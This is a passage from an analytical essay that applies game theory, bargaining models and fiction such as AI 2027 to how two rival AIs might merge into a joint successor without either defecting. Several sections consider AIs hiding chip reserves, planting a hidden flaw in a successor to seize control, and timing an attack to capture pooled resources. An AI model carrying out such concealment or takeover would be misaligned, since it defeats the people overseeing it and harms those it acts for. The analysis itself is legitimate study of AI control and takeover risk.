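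*Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time* (Simon and Stinchcombe, 1989) treats continuous time as discrete time on an infinitely fine grid. It rules out the endless cycle by allowing only strategies whose outcomes converge to the same limit as the grid gets finer, whichever sequence of grids is used.

Under weak conditions, every perfect equilibrium in continuous time has a close counterpart in the game played in rounds, whenever the rounds are short enough. But the counterpart may be only an epsilon-equilibrium, in which a player could still gain slightly by changing its strategy. A continuous-time model in which a merger succeeds may therefore show only that it would succeed between parents who ignored very small gains.

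Stinchcombe considers a prisoner's dilemma played over a fixed stretch of time on an infinitely fine grid. In any exact equilibrium, the players earn nothing, but if they ignore gains slightly larger than the length of one step, they can cooperate throughout and earn the full 3 each. Unlike in Mailath and colleagues' repeated game, the gain from defecting in the last period shrinks with the length of the step. Players therefore need to ignore less as the steps get shorter, though the gain never disappears entirely.

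In practice, a parent also needs time to notice that the other has stopped. Suppose the two parents transfer their goods to each other at a steady rate over 1,000 seconds, and each takes one second to detect a stoppage. Either could withhold the last second's flow, worth 0.1, before the other could react. This is the same temptation as in the last of 1,000 equal rounds. Faster monitoring would reduce the temptation, so continuous transfer is useful, but only as a way to make the last step small.

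### Smallest units and finite time

The main objection to endless schedules is that real resources come in smallest units. A parent cannot usefully hand over a third of a processor, for example. Suppose each party in the shrinking swap owns a million identical units and transfers a third of the remainder in each round. By round 35, less than one unit would remain. With a trillion units, this would take only 69 rounds. Both parties can work out beforehand that there is a last unit, and backward induction can start from it.

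Time is limited as well. Infinitely many rounds would fit into two seconds if the first took one second and each later round took half as long as the one before, but round 31 would then have to take less than a nanosecond.

Costs create a similar limit. Pitchford and Snyder assume that observing and repaying an instalment is free, and they note that any fixed cost would bring unraveling back, because the remaining gains would eventually be too small to cover it. In the swap, if each delivery costs its sender 0.1, the total gain of 50 can cover at most 500 rounds, and parties that know this can rule out a 501st.

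Bernheim and Dasgupta's result also depends on players being able to adjust their actions by arbitrarily small amounts. Benoît and Krishna explain that if players have only a finite number of possible actions and a single uncooperative equilibrium, then whenever they depart from it, some player can gain at least a fixed minimum by defecting. As the chance of continuing falls towards zero, further play eventually becomes too unlikely to deter defection, and cooperation unravels from that point.

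I think the objection succeeds as a matter of logic.

But the last of a million units is worth only 0.0001 to its owner, so even a tiny exit cost would secure its transfer. Without an exit cost, the parties would need some other reason to hand it over. Martin and Schlag (2020), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, show that splitting contributions can work if players don't care about very small gains, or if they are socially minded as long as nobody has deviated. Pitchford and Snyder similarly imagine a seller who is "willing to hammer in the last nail for free". An AI that optimizes exactly for its own goals might neither ignore small gains nor be socially minded, which leaves two other replies to the objection.

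#### Hiding which unit is last

The parents might know that there is a last unit without knowing which one it is. Cryptographers use this defence in secret sharing, where several players each hold part of a secret and exchange messages to recover it. *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (2012) explains that such a protocol breaks down if everyone knows which round is the last, however distant that round is. If players could eventually break the encryption, the round by which they could do so has the same effect as a known last round. The paper's protocol gives some players longer lists of data than others, so a player near the end of its own list still can't be confident that the next round is the last.

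In a swap of single units, each worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to the other party, the first mover risks 1 to gain 0.5, so it should keep delivering as long as it thinks there is at most a one-in-three chance that the second mover is down to its last unit and will keep it. But if both parties know that neither owns more than a million units, the millionth would have to be the last, and they can reason backward from there. They must therefore be uncertain enough to have no agreed upper limit.

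Merging parents would find it hard to arrange a schedule with no last step. How much weight the successor gives each parent's goals depends on that parent's strength, so each parent has a reason to demand a full account of what the other owns. A random device could hide when the transfers will stop, but it couldn't keep them going after the resources ran out.

Doubt about the other parent's motives may be easier to preserve. Benoît and Krishna show that players can cooperate in a long finite game if there is a small chance that each is indifferent between all outcomes. An indifferent player loses nothing by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, and the chance of facing such a player can be enough to discipline the others. The doubt only has to be about the end of the game, so they describe it as allowing for "senility" rather than irrationality. AIs may be unable to verify what code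 a partner is running, so some of this doubt could survive even between parents that know each other's resources exactly. It would still be a fragile basis for a merger, because better inspection would remove it.

#### Merging only part of the resources

The parents could also keep some resources out of the merger, so that the last transfer isn't the end of their dealings. This helps only if what happens to those resources depends on how the parents behaved. If each parent keeps a tenth of what it owns whether or not it makes its last transfer, it still gains by withholding that transfer.

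Benoît and Krishna describe an arrangement that does better. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting in the last period gains 3. At the start, each puts a small deposit into a joint account, which grows to 8 by the end. Each then names a way to divide the 8. They get that division if they name the same one, and nothing otherwise. They plan to take 4 each if both have cooperated and, if one has defected, to give all 8 to the other. A defector therefore gains 3 but loses its 4 from the account. The punishment is credible because once a defector expects the other player to claim everything, it can't gain by naming a different division.

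With such an account, the players can cooperate even in a period they know is the last. The deposits may not need to run for long either. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) finds that, with deposits, a horizon of two or three periods is enough for cooperation in most prisoner's dilemmas where players could cooperate if the game never ended.

This reply is really an objection to premise 2, because the merger still has a last step, but a parent that defects there loses too much of its deposit for defection to be worthwhile. Someone must also hold the joint account, and two AIs without an outside judge may have nobody but the successor to do it. Keeping resources back has a drawback too, since the parents remain independent powers that may need to guard against each other. Leaving 1 percent outside might sacrifice very little if most of the benefit of merging comes from pooling resources, but even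 a small remainder could sacrifice a lot if the benefit comes from no longer having a rival.

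## Whether a half-built merger can punish defection

Two AIs with no court and no other trading partners can still discourage defection if the system they are building can punish it. Its ability to do so depends on where resources go when a parent AI hands them over.

In a swap, the resources each party gives up go to the other. Suppose two equally strong AIs exchange computer chips that are equally useful for fighting. Each gets a chip for every chip it gives up, so they are still about equally strong when the last transfer comes. If one AI keeps the last chip it owes, the other still wants it but is no better able to take it than before the exchange began.

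In pooling, each transfer of resources to the successor strengthens it and weakens a parent, so a parent that defects near the end might face a system that holds nearly everything the two parents once owned. But if that parent could capture the successor, it would get all of those resources at once. Pooling can therefore make the last step the safest in the merger or the most dangerous.

### Replacing two AIs chip by chip

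One detailed account of a successor that protects a merger still in progress comes from fiction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about how superhuman AI might arrive, with two alternative endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues researched the story extensively but say that much of it is guesswork. In both endings, an American AI and a Chinese AI settle their rivalry by designing a joint successor, Consensus-1, which carries out a compromise between them.

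In the ending that describes the bargain more fully, the American AI is stronger, so it gets most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI gets the rest. Neither trusts the other, so they make Consensus-1's overriding aim to enforce the deal, whatever orders it later receives, and design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Over several months, both countries replace their old chips with the new ones and monitor each other's progress, keeping a similar pace so that neither can gain an advantage by backing out.

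An appendix explains why this might work without trust. If one side defects when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight all of its rival's infrastructure and the 30 percent of its own that already runs the new AI. Either side could easily hide some data centres, but once Consensus-1 runs on most of that side's chips, it will use them to search for the hidden centres. Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that breaking the treaty, openly or in secret, would be extremely risky.

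### How large an advantage a defector needs

A simple model can illustrate how strong this protection is at each stage, though its numbers don't describe any real system.

Suppose each parent starts with 1 unit of fighting strength and has moved a share s of it to the successor. A parent that defects keeps 1 − s. It faces the other parent's remaining 1 − s and the successor's 2s, which add up to 1 + s. If s is 30 percent, the defector has 0.7 against 1.3, as in the *AI 2027* example.

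The defector may gain something from surprise, since by striking first it might destroy many of its opponents' weapons before they can respond. Let f be the number of times more effective this makes its forces. The defector wins if

f(1 − s) > 1 + s

Defection therefore stops being advantageous once s reaches (f − 1)/(f + 1). This happens when a third of the resources have moved if surprise doubles the defector's strength, and when half have moved if surprise triples it.

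The advantage a defector needs also rises steeply as the merger goes on. It is about 1.86 when 30 percent of the resources have moved and 19 when 90 percent have. The unraveling argument depends on defection being worthwhile at the last step, but in this model an attack is most likely to succeed early and least likely to succeed at the last step.

The model may also explain why the story in *AI 2027* relies on replacing more than 30 percent of the chips. In the story, the AIs expect the treaty to be secure once a large majority of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, because a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war at home. In the model, a defector would need an advantage of 5 once two-thirds of the chips had been replaced.

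At the start, any advantage f above 1 is enough to win. But the parents already faced that danger before agreeing to merge. If f stays the same, a parent that could win after a tenth of the transfers could have won more easily before the first one. The merger makes an attack more tempting only if it increases f, for example because inspectors learn where a parent keeps its weapons, or because replacing chips takes some of its defences offline.

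The parents can also shorten the dangerous period by choosing what to move first. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest replacing the most important chips early, so that a defector soon has a lot to lose. Suppose the first tenth of the chips to be replaced provide a third of each parent's strength. Once both parents have replaced them, a defector needs an advantage of 2, compared with 1.22 if every chip mattered equally.

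War wastes resources, so even a parent that could win might prefer to finish the merger. But a parent could also defect without attacking, by quietly keeping its last chip and hoping that the successor won't punish it. In the earlier pooling example, a unit of resources was worth 1 to its owner, and the successor's use of it was worth 0.6 to each parent. If each parent starts with 100 units, one that keeps its last unit gains 0.4. By then the successor holds 199 units, and its work is worth about 119 to that parent. If the parents have built the successor to do 1 percent less for a parent that cheats, the cheat loses about 1.2, three times what it gained. The successor might also be strong enough to take the unit.

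The parents can penalize their own exit in this way without help from anyone outside the merger. But they would have to be careful about where the lost share goes. If it goes to the other parent, that parent has a reason to make its partner look like a cheat.

### If the successor is weak or disloyal

All of this assumes that the successor is already running, keeps to the agreement and is able to fight. Its ability to fight is doubtful, because some of its chips may sit in the defecting parent's data centres and depend on that parent's electricity. The parent could cut the power before attacking.

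Suppose a defector disables everything it has handed over. It still faces 1 unit of resources, made up of what the other parent kept and what that parent gave to the successor, so it wins if f(1 − s) > 1. The table compares the advantage it needs in this case with the advantage it needs against a successor that fights at full strength and against one that does nothing.

| Share each parent has moved | Whole successor fights | Defector disables its own share | Successor does nothing |
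|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 percent | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 30 percent | 1.86 | 1.43 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 90 percent | 19 | 10 | 1 |

Disabling the chips it handed over helps the defector, but it still can't use them, so an attack gets harder as the merger proceeds. The middle column also fits a less aggressive design. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out a state's instructions except where this would breach a treaty. If the chips a defector had handed over ran such agents, they might refuse to join its attack but not fight against it. The defector would then be in the same position as if it had switched them off, provided that the other parent's chips could still defend that parent.

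A disloyal successor would be much worse than a weak one. Suppose each parent starts with 1 unit of resources, and one has hidden a flaw in the successor's design that lets it take control. When 90 percent of the resources have moved to the successor, that parent commands 1.9 units and the other has 0.1, a nineteenfold advantage even without surprise. The disloyal parent would do best to cooperate until the transfer is complete and then use the flaw.

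Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can build a reliably loyal successor today. They expect it to be easy once researchers have solved the problem of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because a method that can make such a system follow a company's specification should also make it follow a treaty. They may be right about the method, but the two parents also have to convince each other that they used it honestly. If one is much better at designing AIs, the other may be unable to find a flaw its partner hid.

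The parents don't have to transfer resources at the same pace to deter an attack, as long as the successor fights the attacker. Suppose each parent starts with 1 unit, and A has moved 10 percent of its resources to the successor while B has moved half. If A attacks, its remaining 0.9 units face B's 0.5 and the successor's 0.6, or 1.1 in total. To win, A would need surprise to multiply its strength by about 1.22. The same would be true if B had moved nothing, because whatever B gives up goes to the successor, which fights on B's side. But if the successor fails to fight, A has 0.9 against B's 0.5 and wins even without surprise. Matching the transfers protects each parent in case the successor doesn't work.

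#### Hidden reserves

The parents might also have undeclared resources. If a parent hides an extra 5 percent, it has 0.15 units to fight with after 90 percent of the declared resources have moved, and needs an advantage of about 13 instead of 19. When the merger is complete, it still has 0.05 units against the successor's 2, so it needs an advantage of 40. A small reserve doesn't make an immediate attack much more promising.

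A hidden cluster could be more useful for research. Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss a case in which two countries agree by treaty to switch off their AI chips, but each hides a few. A hidden cluster with 5 percent of a country's former computing power could do AI research only about 5 percent as fast as the country did before. This might be tolerable for a short time, but over a longer period it would favour whichever side was better at smuggling and spying.

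In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them.

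If a merger took only a year, a reserve of that size wouldn't be much of a threat. But the estimate is for chips that companies have sold and recorded normally, and an AI that expected to merge might have spent years preparing to hide more. Chips may also be a poor measure of strength, because a small stock of weapons could decide who wins.

### Who would carry out the punishment

Plan A also has to deter defection, but it has no joint successor to do this. Instead, each country puts its data centres where the other could destroy them. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* also describes each country holding kill switches for chips its rival has acquired since the deal.

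Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that either country would carry out a threat to destroy the other's data centres. Its paper *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers what China would do if the United States defected. If China destroyed American data centres, it would bring about the destruction of its own. Each country keeps some older chips in storage, and the United States has far more of them, so China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. China might also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent the United States from rebuilding quickly. It might reasonably decide to keep its data centres and join the race instead. If the United States expected this, the threat wouldn't deter it.

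Even a country willing to punish a defector could act too late, because the defector might need only days to gain a decisive lead. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval.

The successor that the parents are building could itself punish defection. If they have built it to enforce the agreement whatever happens, it doesn't have to decide whether punishment is worthwhile. It is also better placed than a rival government to notice cheating quickly, because it runs inside both parents' infrastructure. And it can punish a defector by taking resources for its own use, so punishing doesn't have to leave it with fewer resources.

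A half-built merger would still need a clear rule for what counts as defection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and both sides know this. No sign as clear shows that a country has started a dangerous AI project. A country might also set off the mutual destruction for its own reasons, for example because its economy depends less on AI chips than its rival's.

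If the parents follow a schedule, both can see whether a chip has arrived on time, but secret weapons research is much harder to detect. If the successor acts on suspicion, a misunderstanding could start a war between parents that both meant to cooperate. If it waits for proof, it might respond too late.

### If the pooled resources sit idle

The parents could leave the pool switched off until every transfer is complete, which would avoid some of these difficulties, such as having to trust a half-built successor with weapons. Unfortunately, this reverses the result, because the pool can't punish defection while it is switched off.

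If the pool is idle, only the parents can fight, and each has 1 − s units. They stay evenly matched however much they transfer, so any advantage above 1 is enough to win at every stage, as the last column of the table shows. The pool that the winner can take grows from 0.2 units after 10 percent of the transfers to 1.8 units after 90 percent.

Hidden reserves also become more dangerous as the merger proceeds. Suppose each parent declares 1 unit of resources, but one hides an extra 0.02 and has no advantage from surprise. At the start it has 1.02 units against 1, a negligible advantage. When 99 percent of the declared resources have moved, it has 0.03 against 0.01. It is now three times as strong as the other parent, and whichever parent wins gets the 1.98 units already transferred.

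The last transfer is worse still. Suppose B has handed over everything and A has one small armed unit left. Nobody can stop A from taking the whole pool. Dividing the last transfer into smaller pieces doesn't help much, because A needs only enough force to seize an undefended pool. Unlike in a swap, A could gain nearly everything both parents owned, so only an enormous loss from exiting would outweigh the temptation. B can foresee this and won't be the first to hand over the last of its resources, so the merger unravels.

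Locks on the pool might help if breaking them took longer than starting the successor. Without such locks, a successor that starts running only at the end can't punish anyone while the parents are still deciding whether to finish.

Forethought's main criticism of Plan A describes a similar danger. The plan would hold back improvements in AI software from about 2030 while countries went on building chips. Forethought compares these chips to dry tinder, because a defector could use them to improve its AI much faster than it could have before the deal. By 2033, the world would have about 100 times as much computing power. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI improvement about five times as fast, so what would have taken a year could take about two weeks. Companies would use the chips to run permitted AIs, but this wouldn't protect the agreement, and a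 defector could gain more by breaking it the longer it lasted.

### The wait for enough chips

Even parents that want a successor that works from the start may be unable to build one. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a second fictional scenario that changes some of *AI 2027*'s assumptions. Three AIs agree to divide the resources of space, half to one and a quarter to each of the others. They design a new Consensus-1 to enforce this, along with a public arms-control treaty. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs expect it to take nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only it.

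For the first few months, the deal depends on cruder methods that inspectors can check in person. Governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. They also cut the high-speed cables between the chips still in use, so nobody can train a new AI on them. Intelligence agencies search for hidden chips and hope these make up less than 5 percent of the total. A surveillance programme monitors for biological weapons, which could give one side a decisive advantage even if no chips are transferred.

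Later, tamper-resistant devices let auditors confirm that data centres aren't training new AIs, and governments allow the fast connections again. The first of the new chips arrive in the spring. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips and the most dangerous period is over, although the three AIs are still not entirely sure they built their private agreement into it correctly.

According to the commentary on the scenario, the AIs' need for each other is too fragile a basis for the final deal, because one side could make a sudden technical advance and defeat the others. Earlier in the story, two of the AIs cooperate because neither can seize power alone. Each would do best to cooperate only until it can win without its partner, and then defect.

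In the model, a parent's military advantage, f, might grow during the merger. Suppose two parents transfer their resources at a steady rate over 12 months, while one secretly improves its weapons, so that its f rises from a starting value of 1. If f doubles every six months, the successor gains strength quickly enough that attacking is never worthwhile. If f doubles every two months, an attack would succeed at almost any time until the last two weeks. The shutdown is expensive, but it slows this growth while the successor is still too weak to deter anyone.

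The shutdown creates its own dangers. A defector that restarted its share of the idle chips before the others could respond might gain a large lead. With legal training halted, a hidden cluster with even 5 percent of the world's computing power might also progress faster than anyone else.

The deal survives all this in the scenario, but the scenario's author thinks a collapse into world war was just as plausible, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1, ran into problems, and then took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. The two scenarios are therefore not independent evidence that rival AIs would choose this kind of successor or get through the months before it could protect them.

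## When a small transfer moves a large amount of power

Transferring resources in equal amounts doesn't guarantee a gradual merger, because one transfer may shift far more power than the others. A country that gives up one percent of its land may lose little power, unless that land includes the only mountain pass on its border. Similarly, a parent in a merger might hand over nine-tenths of its resources and still be able to defend itself, then lose that ability after one more small transfer.

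### How much a small lead is worth

Economists who study lobbying, patent races and wars often use a contest function, which turns each side's resources into a chance of winning. A common version is

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here x and y are the two sides' resources, and p is the chance that the side with x wins. The exponent m determines how much a lead matters. If m is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources, as in a raffle. If m is very large, a side with even slightly more resources almost always wins.

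Suppose two parents start with 50 units each, and one transfers a unit to the other. At 51–49, the stronger parent's chance of winning a war is 51 percent if m is 1, about 60 percent if m is 10, and about 98 percent if m is 100.

Whether the stronger parent would attack depends on what it could get by finishing the merger. In the table, finishing is worth half of all the resources to each parent. A war would destroy 20 percent of them and leave the loser with nothing. Leaving the merger would cause no other losses.

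| m | Chance of winning at 51–49 | Expected share from attacking | Temptation | Largest lead that doesn't tempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 41% | −9 points | 62.5–37.5 |
| 10 | 60% | 48% | −2 points | 51.3–48.7 |
| 100 | 98% | 79% | +29 points | 50.1–49.9 |

If m is 1, a parent can be 25 units ahead without gaining from an attack. If m is 100, it would gain from attacking with a lead of only about a quarter of a unit, so the steps have to be about a hundred times smaller.

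Nobody knows what m would be in a conflict between AIs, and it probably depends on how they fight. If they tried to break into each other's computers, the first to find a serious flaw might win outright, which would make m large. Scattered and well-protected factories would be harder to take all at once, so a small lead in a war over them might give little advantage.

### Giving ground to a rival

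Political scientists have studied a similar problem in bargaining over territory. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that negotiate repeatedly over land. In each round, state 1 proposes a division, and state 2 either accepts it or starts a destructive war that eliminates the loser. The more land a state already holds, the better its chance of winning. A concession therefore leaves state 2 weaker in the next round, and state 1 can't commit to not asking for more.

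One might expect state 2 to fight immediately instead of letting this begin. Fearon proves that it never fights if three conditions hold:

- Neither state likes gambling for its own sake.
- The states can divide the land as finely as they like.
- The chance of winning changes smoothly as land changes hands.

State 1 can then always find a demand small enough that state 2 would rather accept it than pay for a war.

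This is encouraging for gradual transfers, but the peace can be very unfair. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and a war does as much damage to state 2 as it would earn from owning all the land for two rounds. If a gain next round counts for 90 percent of a gain now, state 1 takes 2 percent of all the land each round. Starting from an even split, state 2 has nothing left after 25 rounds, even though fighting would never have made it better off.

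A merger could fail in the same way even if no single step were worth going to war over. If one parent got ahead, it could repeatedly ask for slightly better terms, and the other might give in every time.

How far concessions go depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning. If a small change in land changes the odds a lot, as when m is well above 1, the side that starts ahead eventually takes everything or almost everything. If it changes the odds only a little, concessions tend to stop at a roughly even split.

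Peace can break down when a small transfer causes a large jump in power. In one of Fearon's examples, a river runs halfway between two capitals, and a state that gains land on the far bank can overrun the other. Suppose state 1 fights slightly better and would rather go to war than accept the river as a permanent border. State 2 would give up a strip of land to avoid war, but any strip on its own bank would let state 1 conquer the rest. Both would be better off if state 1 took the strip and stopped there, but state 1 can't credibly promise to stop, so they fight. Fearon suggests the Golan Heights as a possible real example of such territory.

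Land that comes in indivisible units creates the same difficulty. However small the units are, a patient enough state would rather fight than give one up to a rival prepared to go to war, because the loss would weaken the state in every later round. A round in this model includes the time a state needs to turn new land into military strength. Two AIs that could use captured chips within hours might therefore count as extremely patient, which would make small indivisible units a more serious problem for them than for countries.

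### Shifts that outweigh the cost of war

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, is behind several kinds of war. A side that is weak now but expects to become strong would like to avoid war by promising its rival a generous share later. But once strong, it could fight for a better deal, so the rival won't believe any promise that leaves the stronger side with less than it could get by fighting. If the believable promises are too small, the rival attacks while it still has the advantage.

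Let B be the value of everything the two sides have to divide, now and in the future. Let M₁ and M₂ be what each could secure by fighting, and let δ be the discount factor. If side 1 is growing stronger, bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side of this inequality measures how much side 1's power grows from one period to the next. The right side is what the two sides would save by not fighting. Peace can last only if the shift in power does not exceed this saving.

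When both sides are very patient and a war would destroy a fraction d of the resources, a single lasting rise in one side's chance of winning leads to war if it is greater than d/(1 − d). If a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, the two sides can avoid war after a rise of up to 25 percentage points. If it would destroy only 5 percent, the limit is about 5 points. AIs that could fight without much destruction would therefore have to be especially careful about sudden shifts in power.

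Powell uses this to qualify Fearon's result that a jump in power of any size could start a war between patient states. That result still holds if the side demanding land also sets the terms. If the side giving up land sets them, it keeps what both sides save by avoiding war, so it can accept a jump of up to d/(1 − d).

Breaking a large shift into small ones doesn't necessarily prevent a war. Suppose one side's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 90 percent in eight steps of 5 points, and a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. Each step is well below the limit of 25 points. But if the declining side fights at the start, it can expect 40 percent of the resources. If it waits, its rival will eventually be able to secure 72 percent by fighting, which leaves the declining side at most 28 percent, so a very patient side will fight at the start. In Fearon's example, the losing state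 gives in only because it loses its land slowly enough to enjoy the rest for many rounds.

Merging parents can avoid this by taking turns. When A hands over a slice, B is ahead until its own next transfer restores the balance. The shifts don't accumulate, so the parents mainly need to limit the largest lead either one ever holds.

### Thresholds in votes and keys

Some thresholds are natural, such as rivers and mountain passes, but people also create them on purpose. In a company with two shareholders and simple majority voting, a shareholder gains control by going from 50 to 51 percent of the votes but gains nothing by going from 20 to 21 percent.

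Cryptographic keys can have equally sharp thresholds. An owner can split a key into nine shares so that unlocking a vault takes any five of them. Suppose a parent locks up its data centres this way and gives the successor one share at a time, without keeping copies. All nine transfers look alike, but control moves with the fifth, when the successor has enough shares to unlock the data centres and the parent, with four left, no longer does.

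The parents could choose a different threshold. If the vault needs six shares, the parent can't open it alone after the fourth transfer, and the successor can't open it alone until the sixth. In between, they have to cooperate, so neither can empty the vault alone, but the parent can hold out for better terms. If the vault needs only four shares, either can open it alone after the fourth and fifth transfers, and they may race to empty it first.

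### The last few nuclear weapons

Nuclear disarmament may have a threshold at the end. In one version of Fearon's model, a state with no resources is sure to lose, but a state with even a few has a reasonable chance of winning. Nuclear weapons might work similarly, since a country with a few dozen warheads may be able to deter one with thousands. Cutting an arsenal from 5,000 warheads to 4,000 would then barely change the balance of power, while giving up the last few could change it completely.

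*Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (Perkovich and Acton, 2009) treats verifying the transition to zero nuclear weapons as a separate problem. To detect rearmament, inspectors would need more access to every country with nuclear reactors, enrichment plants or uranium reserves, including countries that have never had a bomb. Governments would also have to enforce the ban more quickly and firmly than they usually enforce international rules.

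In a later book, Acton uses deterrence theory and early Cold War experience to argue that most problems people associate with small arsenals don't come from their size. If so, countries might safely make very deep cuts, although the step to zero could still be different.

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, doubts that having no nuclear weapons would be safer than having a small number. Countries that had given up their weapons would still know how to make them, and enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in a refrigerator's freezer. Each government would have to assume that others had kept some. If a war seemed likely, they would race to rebuild, and the first to succeed could bomb its rivals' nuclear facilities or demand that they surrender. A few weapons could then decide the outcome, though they would hardly matter if each side had thousands.

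Some people hope that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could prevent cheating on disarmament. Ford (2010) examines this idea, known as "weaponless deterrence", in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*. The idea is that a country won't rearm because it expects others to rearm in response. Schelling thinks such a world would be tense, with every former nuclear power ready to rebuild at short notice and under pressure to strike first.

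The parents in a merger also end up with no independent power. A hidden copy of a parent, with enough chips to run it, would be a bit like plutonium kept secretly after nuclear disarmament. The copy would be most dangerous if the successor couldn't yet defend itself.

### Disarming after a civil war

The two sides in a civil war face something closer to a merger, since peace usually requires them to form one state with one army. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, asks why they so rarely negotiate such a peace. Between 1940 and 1990, negotiation ended 55 percent of wars between states but only 20 percent of civil wars.

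Walter's explanation is that countries can keep their armies when they make peace, so a broken treaty needn't leave them much worse off than before, but governments and rebels have to disband or combine theirs. They can do this slowly and in turns, but at some point each side can no longer defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack.

Evidence from 41 civil wars seems to support this. The two sides held serious talks in 17 of them. In six of those, an outside power promised to protect both sides while they carried out the agreement, and all six settlements lasted at least five years. Only two of the other 11 wars, in Colombia and Yemen, ended in a lasting settlement. In both, the leaders had relied on loosely committed fighters whose loyalty they could buy, so the rivals didn't have to disband organised armies of their own.

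The evidence covers only seventeen negotiations, and outside powers may have preferred to offer protection where peace already looked likely. Two of the guarantees involved more than ten thousand foreign troops, who might have imposed peace instead of just protecting it. In a later book on civil wars up to 1992, Walter again found few settlements without outside help, but the book covers many of the same conflicts.

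Another of the theory's predictions failed. If disarming is the main obstacle, wars over secession should be easier to settle, because the two sides could keep their armies on either side of a new border. Only one of the seven separatist wars ended in a settlement, and in that case, Sudan, the country stayed together. Fear of disarming isn't the only thing that prevents agreement.

Two AIs with no outside judge would be in the same position as the 11 pairs of opponents without a protector, unless the successor could protect them. Walter argues that a protector is believable if it has its own reasons to keep its promise, is strong enough to punish either side, and can show that it means to act. A successor might meet all three conditions, but it would have to be strong enough before either parent became defenceless.

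### Ways around a threshold

The parents could base the size of each step on power instead of resources. Suppose they transfer resources to a pool that can't yet fight, and whoever wins a war gets everything. Equal slices of resources become dangerous near the end. If each parent has two slices left and one transfers a slice first, the other briefly has twice as many resources. It would then have a 67 percent chance of winning a war if m is 1, and a 99.9 percent chance if m is 10.

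The parents can prevent this by handing over a fixed fraction of what they have left each round, as in the shrinking swap, so the ratio between them never gets too large. Under the earlier assumptions about the costs and benefits of war, that fraction could be up to 40 percent if m is 1, about 5 percent if m is 10, and about 0.5 percent if m is 100. Moving 99 percent of the resources would then take roughly 9, 90 or 900 rounds.

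But this never gets them to zero, so they still need something else to protect the last transfer, such as a successor that can fight. They also have to estimate m. If they think it is 10 when it is 100, steps that look cautious will be about ten times too large.

Splitting the transfer into smaller steps doesn't help when a key needs five shares, because half of the fifth share unlocks nothing. The parents could instead divide the resources equally among a hundred vaults, each with a separate key, so that no single share would release more than 1 percent. This works only if no vault contains something that would give its owner control of the rest, such as the most powerful weapons. If the parents can't divide such a thing, they could draw lots for it, which Powell notes would be better for both than fighting, provided they could commit to the result.

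#### Dividing control by domain

Each parent could also keep control of something the other needs while the handover continues. The 1972 agreement in Sudan gave the south its own regional government and tax revenue, and it split the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. The only outside guarantee was a promise from the Ethiopian emperor. Walter finds a similar pattern in the other protected settlements, where rivals that kept more political and military power of their own needed less outside protection. This evidence is only suggestive because there are just six cases.

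Some domains matter much more than others. During the conflict in what is now Zimbabwe, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather let the white minority have every seat in parliament than control of the army. If one parent keeps the weapons and the other keeps the factories, the parent with the weapons may take the factories.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026) suggests that great powers could merge one function at a time. It compares this to the European Union, whose members gradually combined their trade policies, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies. One aim was to make war between them harder to imagine by making them depend on each other.

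Parents that stopped partway would still have to guard against each other, however, and Powell shows that having to spend resources on defence can cause a war even without a sudden shift in power. Suppose a war would permanently destroy 20 percent of the resources, but guarding against one uses 25 percent every year. If both sides are patient enough, at least one would rather fight, because the winner could stop spending resources on defence.

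#### Moving both shares together

The parents could also keep their transfers matched. Forethought considers a similar arrangement in which two great powers grow in proportion and retaliate against any attempt to pull ahead. This works only if each can observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough, both care enough about future cooperation, and no single defection would be decisive.

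How hard it is to meet the last condition depends on the contest function. A one-unit lead leaves the outcome of a war fairly uncertain if m is 10, but is nearly decisive if m is 100. The difficulty also depends on attitudes to risk. In Forethought's example, each power can have 5,000 units under a deal or gamble on a race where the winner gets 10,000 and the loser gets 1. A power that values each tenfold increase equally needs about a 92 percent chance of winning before it prefers the race. If m is 10, it would keep to the deal until it was ahead by about 56 to 44. An AI that valued every unit equally would prefer the race once its chance was about 50 percent, so it would be much harder to deter.

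Forethought also doubts that the two sides could monitor each other well enough, because the technologies needed to break away might be easy to build up in secret. Each side could put an AI system in charge of enforcing the deal against itself, but the other side would still have to verify what that system was doing. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal is possible, though more hopeful than not.

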